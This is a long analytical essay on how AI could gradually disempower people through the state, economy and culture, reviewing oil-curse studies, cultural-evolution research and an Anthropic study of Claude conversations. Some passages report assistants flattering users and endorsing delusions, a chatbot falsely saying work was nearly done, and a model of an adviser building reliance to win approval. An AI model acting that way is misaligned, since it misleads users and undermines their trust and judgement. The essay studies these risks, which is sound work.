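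AI is also entering military decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US command strategy in which AI analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. Defence contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones automatically.

International limits on weapons that operate with little or no human oversight are at an early stage. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says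 it contains no firm commitment.

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors can check nuclear weapons by physical measurement. Under one Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. There is no comparable test of what an AI system will do. Rules for war also might not cover drones that a government uses against crowds at home, the use that matters most for citizens' influence over the state.

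### Officials

Government departments need staff, and the staff use their judgement. A benefits officer may accept a form that arrives a day late, and a civil servant who thinks a policy is unlawful can object, leak it or resign. AI systems could handle far more cases than staff can, apply the rules more consistently and eventually cost less. Kulveit and colleagues expect some real benefits, including less petty corruption. But a government that used AI in place of officials could introduce a harsh policy overnight, without having to persuade thousands of people to carry it out.

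Officials have sometimes used their judgement against people, as registrars in the American South did when they stopped Black citizens from voting. Automation could therefore make some decisions fairer, but it also leaves applicants without a person to argue with. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how this could go wrong in welfare systems that make decisions automatically. Citizens and officials stop exchanging reasons, and people either give up or resist in scattered ways. The administration then treats their protests as disruption and becomes more defensive.

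One current example is a Pentagon pilot programme, launched in October 2026, that will use AI to manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). The memo behind it presents AI as a way to fix outdated and dysfunctional procedures. Better procedures could help officials release documents sooner. But classification determines what citizens can find out about their government, and an official who handles a document can question whether it should be secret. How much the programme affects this check will depend on how many of the decisions people still make.

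### Laws and courts

People write, interpret and enforce today's laws, which limits how complicated the laws can become. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to draft legislation and even decide cases. The law might then become so complicated that nobody could use it without AI. A tenant fighting an eviction, for example, would have to trust one AI system to explain what another had decided. Citizens would find it harder to hold the state to its own rules.

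*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will probably keep these powers in law, but an election result changes little unless officials, police and courts act on it. Today, the people who do these jobs live under the same laws as everyone else and can refuse to serve a government that ignores the result.

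*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI weakens the state rather than strengthening it, and weakens the law too, as companies such as the software firm Palantir establish themselves in health, tax and defence departments and the state becomes their customer. Citizens lose oversight whether AI strengthens or weakens the state, but the remedies differ. A stronger state might help if companies are taking over public functions, but it could make matters worse if the state no longer needs its citizens.

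Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results if states come to depend less on their citizens in all these ways at once. In relative disempowerment, crime is low and public services are good, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats its people as a threat or a nuisance, and citizens struggle to keep basic freedoms. Citizens might be unable to make the state choose the milder result.

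### The intelligence curse

No state has yet run without human soldiers or officials, so those parts of the theory have no direct historical test. But some states, known as rentier states, already depend little on taxing their citizens because they live on other income, such as oil revenue. Drago and Laine argue that AI revenue would have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". The name is based on the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with valuable resources to do worse than others.

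One argument is that governments and companies act out of self-interest, investing in people who bring them money or could threaten their hold on power. A state gains from building schools, for example, because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did the work instead, spending on schools would no longer pay for itself. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its people might also fall behind countries that did not.

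Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run the government and the army, and AI could take over that work too.

### Does oil revenue make countries less democratic?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. It scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. It allowed for income, the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Greater reliance on oil went with less democracy five years later. For a country as reliant as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and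 other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private sellers.

Ross also examined why oil might have this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods tended to be more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. The explanation closest to the dependence theory therefore accounted for only a small part of the effect, and Ross described the evidence on causes as suggestive. Because the test counted taxes on company profits, a state that funded itself by taxing AI companies would resemble the more democratic countries in the data, although none of those countries had companies that employed almost nobody.

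Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil, so they collected data going back to 1800 and modeled changes within each country. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited or shown no effect. Ross had already reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant in a version of the 2001 analysis that controlled for fixed differences between countries.

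Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and took the profits themselves. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980. The later effect remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for fixed differences between countries. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had examined the 53 countries without a comparison group. Those countries became slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil made much more progress.

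This history suggests that how much a government needs its citizens depends on whether the revenue reaches it. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would be more like oil states before the 1970s. They would become more like later oil states if they captured the profits through taxes or public ownership. But a government would probably have to capture the profits to support people who had lost their wages.

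Other researchers still doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and political freedom. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. The 2001 data partly support a regional explanation, because controlling for the Arabian Peninsula reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60%.

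The evidence therefore best supports a fairly narrow version of the curse, in which oil revenue has helped some autocratic governments avoid becoming democracies since about 1980. This is a reason to worry about autocracies that come to depend on AI revenue. It is much weaker evidence that such revenue would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

### Did Norway's institutions protect its citizens?

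When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable civil service with little corruption. The government now gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

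Ross's estimates also suggest that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would reduce democracy by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Richer countries often have stronger institutions too, so these figures cannot separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth.

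The evidence suggests that institutions built before the revenue arrives protect citizens. But Norway is a mild test of what AI might do, because about 70% of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the state needs Norwegians to teach in its schools, police its streets and serve in its army. Nobody knows whether the same institutions would have protected citizens if the state had needed none of this. Drago and Laine also warn that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and that they are hard to build quickly.

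### Do states provide schools and healthcare because they need people?

Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* states that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

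Neither government relied much on its people's taxes, so taxation cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog explain it by arguing that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did, build welfare states to win people over. Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove this threat through better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. If they are right, automating soldiers and police would be more dangerous than the loss of tax revenue. Evidence from the oil states cannot settle this, because their rulers have always needed people to defend them.

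The history of schools complicates the theory further. Kulveit and colleagues cite 2022 research by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support their claim that states introduced public education because they depended on their citizens. But Paglayan found that rulers, frightened by mass violence, built schools largely to maintain social order by teaching children obedience. These rulers did depend on their people not to rebel, which gave them a reason to mould their citizens as well as to serve them.

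Paglayan's finding weakens the idea that depending on their citizens made states benevolent. Spending on schools could still fall, because a government that funds them to keep order might spend less if AI offered a cheaper way to do so. Or it might keep the schools open and use AI to teach obedience more effectively.

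## How could people lose influence over culture and their own judgement?

People pick up most of their beliefs and habits outside school, from table manners to political slogans, by copying their families, their friends, and what they read or see on screens. Researchers use "culture" to mean everything that people learn from one another, and many study it much as biologists study species.

This approach, cultural evolution, describes three processes. In variation, somebody does something new, such as a baker who leaves the dough overnight by mistake and gets a better loaf. In transmission, apprentices learn to do the same. In selection, customers prefer the new loaf, so other bakers copy it and the old recipe disappears. A culture can therefore change in ways that none of its members planned or chose. But people have always done the inventing, teaching and choosing, which has given them influence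 over how it changes.

### Why human copiers limited the harm

A practice lasts only as long as people keep learning it, so the people who follow it must feed themselves and raise or recruit enough newcomers to replace them. If a culture leads people to neglect their crops, it loses members, and its neighbours take the land or win over the survivors. Over many generations, the cultures that remain are mostly ones that keep people alive and productive.

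The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required all members to be celibate. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. The limit worked slowly because converts and adopted children kept the sect going for generations.

This limit was also loose, since a practice can make people miserable without stopping them from working and having children. Slavery and foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries. Because culture needed people to pass it on, it had a weak form of implicit alignment, which ruled out the most destructive cultures but did little for people's happiness or freedom.

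AI could lift the limit in two ways. First, AI systems can take over the copying of culture. They already write songs and articles, and they choose what many people see. They also increasingly consume culture, as when an AI agent reads web pages for someone or a developer trains a new model on text that older models wrote. Suppose shopping agents came to favour product descriptions in a dense code that no customer could read. Sellers would adopt the code, other agents would learn it, and it could persist without people passing it on.

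Harmful human cultures would also no longer face the usual economic and military disadvantages. If machines do the farming and the fighting, a country whose people give up on work and children can stay as rich and well defended as its neighbours. Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the argument for gradual disempowerment, accepts this part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that even a movement that advocated human extinction would not lose out economically by acting on its beliefs.

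### Machine culture

Much of the research on AI's role in cultural evolution builds on *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which uses its title to mean culture that machines generate or mediate. The paper argued that intelligent machines were changing cultural variation, transmission and selection at once. The printing press, by comparison, mainly changed transmission. It copied books faster, but people still wrote them and decided which to read.

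Later reviews add feedback loops to this account. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that AI may mediate more of all three processes as people come to depend on it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people also select among AI systems, for instance by abandoning one chatbot for another. Human taste therefore shapes the AI systems that go on to influence it.

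Researchers disagree about how new AI's effect on culture is. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than like intelligent agents, because the models summarise and rearrange what people have already made. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses their view, but expects AI to introduce new evolutionary dynamics as well as speed up the old ones. The old limit still applies if AI only rearranges human culture for human readers, and fails only once a large part of culture no longer has to pass through people.

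Experiments so far have studied culture that does pass through people. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, people copied a better but unintuitive solution from an AI system, but later learners did not adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) found a lasting effect. Its experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, the first generation included three machines, and all later players were human. The machines introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone, according to the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026). The strategy survived through all four later generations.

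This shows that a machine can change human culture in ways that last after the machine is gone, but learning a better strategy did not reduce people's influence. The 2025 experiment's designers also describe machine discoveries that people can neither learn nor preserve, which could make people reliant on the machines. A firm that depended on such a discovery could not go back to human staff without giving up the discovery.

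### A model of shrinking variety

AI may also make culture less varied. People who use AI produce work that others rate as more creative, but the work of many such people is more alike, as *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* reports. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modeled what this could do over many generations. In their model each person tries to copy the most skilled person they can find, and ends up with a skill of

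z′ ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

where z is the expert's skill, α is how far learners typically fall short and β is how much their results vary. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that describes the best of several attempts. Most learners do worse than the expert, but in a large and varied population a few do better, and the next generation copies them.

People can use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions and doing the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. In the main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use cuts both by half. The formula gives the following results for 1,000 people, with illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1.

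| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls short of the expert | Rise in the best skill per generation if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Complement | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Substitute users come closest to the expert, so other people imitate them and their approach takes over. But a population of only substitute users improves half as fast as one without AI, because too few learners do anything unusual enough to beat the expert. In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the substitute population started ahead, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. Competition between groups could favour complement use, but only if the groups stayed fairly separate, which is difficult when everyone uses the same few AI systems.

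The loss of variety is an assumption of this model, based on earlier experiments. The model also tracks skill rather than influence, and a culture that improves slowly might still serve people well. But it provides a worked example in which each person does what works best for them and everyone ends up worse off. This outcome is not inevitable. In experiments where people and AI models took turns building on each other's work, the mixed groups did better than humans or AI alone, and kept more variety than groups of AI systems.

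### Do the people who pay still decide?

Davidson's main objection is that even if AI comes to supply most culture, people will still account for most of the demand if they have most of the money. Whether they will have it depends on the economic argument about who owns capital. If they do, Davidson expects producers, including AI producers, to make what people want. Davidson also expects that some people will fall for addictive or manipulative material, but that they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who flourish.

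Jan Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture would influence what the customers ask for. Kulveit's example was that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money had influenced the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would control this influence too. This answer works better for humanity as a whole than for most people, who would own no such system. Even an owner may just tell a system to maximise viewing time, without choosing which beliefs it spreads.

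Another commenter on Davidson's post gave a different reason to think that people's demand would still shape culture. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty, but advanced AI would make wit plentiful. Even if 99% of AI-generated content promoted AI's interests, the commenter argued, the other 1% could be just as engaging. People could choose whichever they preferred, so a producer's share of the supply would hardly matter.

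Music streaming is an early test of AI's influence on culture. Deezer, a Paris-based streaming company, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks attract only 1–3% of streams, according to the company's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody had faked plays to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

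So AI music has not won much of an audience by flooding a service, as the commenter's argument would predict. But the figures partly reflect Deezer's own choices, because the company detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026, it had removed more than 42 million from recommendations. Few listeners could have avoided AI tracks by ear, since 97% of people in a 2025 survey for Deezer failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. The comparison with uploads also exaggerates the gap, because streams are spread over decades of familiar songs and most new music finds few listeners, whoever made it.

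Other services give some idea of what happens without Deezer's filter. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. Yet 74% of the streaming users in an eight-country survey thought their playlists contained none. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large library is slight exposure. Still, customers cannot use their spending to reject AI music if they don't know they are listening to it. In the same survey, 80% of people wanted AI music to be labelled. Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells its detection technology to other companies.

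Deezer's experience therefore supports a qualified version of Davidson's objection, that demand can restrain AI-made culture when someone identifies it and gives people a choice. It doesn't test Kulveit's reply, because streaming figures record what people play but not how they came to like it. Songs may also matter less for people's influence than the beliefs and values that guide their decisions, and conversations with AI assistants provide more direct evidence about those beliefs and values.

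### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of whether AI assistants disempower the people who use them. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, led it. Two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

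- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentic to their own values; or
- their actions do not fit their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. They might also keep their own view but let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates it. Losing a skill does not count by itself. Under this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off.

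The researchers could rarely observe a user's real values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that protects users' privacy. One AI model screened out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, a conversation in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. More than 95% of the ratings the researchers checked were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since it allows the model to rate a conversation "severe" when a human rated it "moderate".

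Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

Rates were much higher for some subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. The rate for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use, was below 1%.

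The assistant seldom invented falsehoods, and more often agreed too enthusiastically with what users already believed. For example, it agreed that ordinary coincidences proved someone was spying on them. In other conversations, it declared users' partners "toxic" or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Most users accepted these answers, and many returned to ask for more.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the December conversations. True rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant.

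The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over this period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of the total. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

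Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret. Developers often use human ratings to train their models, so people's preferences could lead to assistants that flatter them. However, in a test with 360 artificial prompts, the model Anthropic uses to score answers by human preference neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

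The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it cannot show how anyone changed over time. It also makes no comparison with life without AI. People also hear from friends, horoscopes and internet forums that their suspicions are right and that they should leave their partners, and some users might have received worse advice elsewhere. The results show that the problem exists and is concentrated in personal matters, but they don't show that AI has made people's judgement worse overall.

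### Why people keep asking

High ratings could mean that people enjoy flattery or that they get real help. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller group more closely. The team, from Google and the research firm Gemic, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work.

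Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives, and this feeling affected their use of it more than its mistakes did. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

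Some of these gains are probably real. For example, participants reported better pay and a clearer understanding of a child's diagnosis. But Beacock and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited people who already used AI every day, which left out those who had tried it and given up. They warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability or real power.

Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with large systems and institutions than in other areas. Many felt more in control of their own lives but worried about AI's effect on society, and one German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about it. This fits gradual disempowerment, since people could become more effective in private life while losing influence over the economy or the state.

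The participants who perceived the largest gains tended to have unpredictable lives and little support, and used AI for more sensitive matters. Claude conversations with signs of user vulnerability had higher rates of disempowerment potential. The people who feel most helped by AI may therefore be among those most at risk from it, though no study has measured both perceived gains and disempowerment potential in the same people.

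### How an adviser could build reliance

An assistant that can only give advice may seem safe because its user can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can fail over a long relationship. The fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

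Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's only reward is its user's approval, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round, the adviser can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message reduces approval by 0.1 units now. It also raises ε from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser values approval 5% less for each round it has to wait. The extra approval is worth 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 over 15, which is more. So the adviser does best by giving only helpful answers in a session of 15 rounds, but by starting to build reliance in a session of 16. In an endless relationship with the same numbers, the adviser would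 build reliance for 64 rounds, until its advice determined about 47% of the person's behaviour.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the model implies that a safety test made up of short conversations could miss behaviour that is advantageous only in long ones. The model also helps compare safeguards. Regularly resetting the assistant's influence, for example by erasing its memory, can remove the incentive to build reliance. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control a person can lose from then on. Neither reverses decisions the person has already made on bad advice, and both would also restrict helpful advice.

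Oberman assumes that reliance increases approval. The favourable ratings in the Claude data are consistent with this but do not establish it, since those users may have liked the flattery without relying on the assistant. The model covers only one person and one adviser, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a driver might after inferring from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead.

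### From individuals to humanity

A person can be situationally disempowered and still have influence, as a badly advised president would. The reverse is also possible. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is situationally empowered, but has little influence over anything outside the cell. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the individual kind. For the individual cases to contribute to a loss of influence by humanity, several further things would have to be true:

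- The effects would have to last and build up. Oberman's model shows how they could, but the Claude study saw only single conversations.
- They would have to push many people in similar directions. If one user becomes too trusting and another too suspicious, their errors may largely cancel out in an election. There is evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike, but much less that it does the same to their values.
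- The distorted judgements would have to affect important decisions. The highest rates were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where a bad decision can ruin a friendship but rarely changes a law.
- People would have to be unable to recover. None of these studies followed users for long enough to find out.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests one way the effects could reach the economy and culture. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. A newspaper whose reporters let AI choose their angles and write their opinions might publish faster than its rivals and take their readers, even if the reporters would not endorse the result on reflection. Its rivals would then have to copy it or shrink. Each step is plausible, and the same competitive pressure acts on firms. But nobody has yet shown that teams whose work departs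 from their members' values tend to outcompete others.

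## Would people notice and stop it?

People losing influence over the economy, the state or their culture could still object by voting for a party that promised to protect jobs, going on strike or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues expect such responses to be weaker than they look, because each works through a system that is becoming less dependent on people. Their critics reply that this assumes the public will watch its influence decline and do nothing, and that people have seldom been so passive.

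### How losses spread

Suppose a government requires banks to keep humans in charge of lending. The banks would make more money without the rule, so they lobby against it and pay for advertising that presents human loan officers as slow and biased. If they win, they save on wages and can spend more on the next campaign, while the former loan officers have less to give to the parties and newspapers that took their side. People have then lost some influence over the state and culture as well as the economy.

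Losses of human influence can spread in the other direction too. A government that gets little of its revenue from workers has less reason to stand up to the banks. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give governments unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for the public to organise.

These connections also complicate the remedies. If automation takes away wages, the government can redistribute income. If the government stops responding to citizens, voters and a free press can put pressure on it. If the press fills up with AI-generated propaganda, the government can regulate it or fund something better. Each remedy is sensible by itself, but it relies on another system to protect people, and AI may be weakening that system too.

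Redistribution is the clearest case. Today a worker has two fairly separate protections, a wage and a vote. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in some period. If the failures are independent, the worker has only a 1% chance of losing both. But someone who lives on a state payment depends on the government for both income and rights, so one failure could take away both, and the chance of losing both is closer to 10%.

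The one-off grant of capital that Tom Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would reduce this risk. The government would still have to enforce everyone's ownership, but seizing millions of people's investments would probably provoke more resistance than letting a yearly payment fall behind prices.

Davidson also asked why the three systems, if they start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep one another that way. A healthy democracy can repair an unfair economy, for example. The connections between the systems could spread a recovery as easily as a decline. For them to spread a decline, something has to push all three systems that way at once, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account that push is the falling need for human work and thought. If that push turns out to be weak, the connections would help people recover.

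### Why seeing the problem might not be enough

The head of a toy company may notice that its talking dolls are making children lonelier. The company can stop selling them, but if its rivals carry on, the children will be just as lonely and the company will have lost its customers. To solve the problem, the companies have to agree on a limit or the government has to impose one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that limits on the use of AI would need coordination on an unprecedented scale. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, but almost any firm or person can use one. Mowshowitz reasons that if countries cannot agree to pause AI development, they are even less likely to agree to restrict its use.

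That may be too pessimistic about rules within a country. Governments already restrict how people use cars and medicines, even though both are widely used, and these rules last partly because they bind every competitor in the market. Such rules would be much harder to keep if neighbouring countries could gain a large economic or military advantage by dropping them.

### Would society resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. Many systems also have feedback that opposes change, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. In a society, this feedback could come from people who see what AI is doing, dislike it and organise against it.

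People act on their interpretation of events, even when it is wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, Jedlička notes, the public's explanation for a round of layoffs may matter more than the actual cause. The fall in entry-level jobs began too early for AI to be a likely cause, but voters who blame AI could still demand limits on it.

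Jedlička's examples of organised resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines two decades later. Recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, partly because many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry might defend it just as strongly, and the two sides could come into open conflict.

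The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate about it. Jedlička therefore expects the speed and results of AI's spread to vary from country to country, which is hard to reconcile with a single, worldwide decline.

The best reply is that resistance gets much of its force from the need for human work. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but they did so while the studios still needed people to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt, and Jedlička is right that they say little about how. Still, their argument depends only on resistance getting harder over time.

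A similar reply applies to differences between countries. A country that kept people in charge might set an example that others followed, or it might fall behind and have to copy its neighbours. A large, rich bloc such as the EU could probably withstand being slower than its rivals for some time, but a small country with a hostile neighbour might not.

These replies are weaker against Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity would come earlier, when people expected that point strongly enough to redirect AI development. The prediction could then be self-defeating, because people who act on what they expect to lose can do so while employers and governments still need them.

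Jedlička does not promise a good outcome, because suppressing an uprising may strengthen the existing order and help it last for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but this is limited reassurance because those that failed to escape are no longer here to be counted. The paper also leaves open when each kind of resistance would be decisive. It gives good reasons to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but much weaker reasons to think that people would still have that influence after the struggle.

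### Would a slow loss leave time to respond?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would happen in plain view, so people could study it as it unfolded and use powerful AI to help them respond. An AI takeover, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it becomes obvious. Davidson concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Davidson also thinks that few people would have to cooperate, because the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would make the most important decisions. These leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. They could also ask honest AI systems where events were heading.

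In his best case for the opposing view, Davidson gives reasons why these leaders might fail to cooperate. There might be 20 leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, and hundreds of senior staff and officials with a say. None of them would expect to die, so their personal reasons to act would be fairly weak. Many would have adopted beliefs that justified what they were already doing, and would choose AI assistants that agreed with them.

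Agreements between countries would face a further obstacle. Each side might want AI systems to enforce the deal, but could not trust the other's systems without inspecting their code and training data, which neither would allow for fear of giving away an advantage. Davidson still expects cooperation to be easier than this suggests, because power would probably be concentrated in fewer hands. Cultures also often change when an older generation dies off, and Davidson does not expect that to happen here.

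Some people closest to the technology may not see a transfer of power as a loss. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it (cited in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

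The main problem with Davidson's argument is that a gradual process may still be fast. In a summary by the writer Benjamin Todd, the whole process takes perhaps 5–10 years. Mowshowitz, discussing that summary, thinks people could lose any realistic way back even sooner. A major law can take several years to write, pass and enforce. The early stages might also look like success. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies depended on them. So how long the decline takes matters less than whether people notice it while they can still reverse it.

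### A model of erosion and correction

A simple model makes the problem of timing more precise. Let *h* be human influence, from 0 for none to 1 for full influence, and suppose that it changes as follows:

dh/dt = b·h(1 − h) − a

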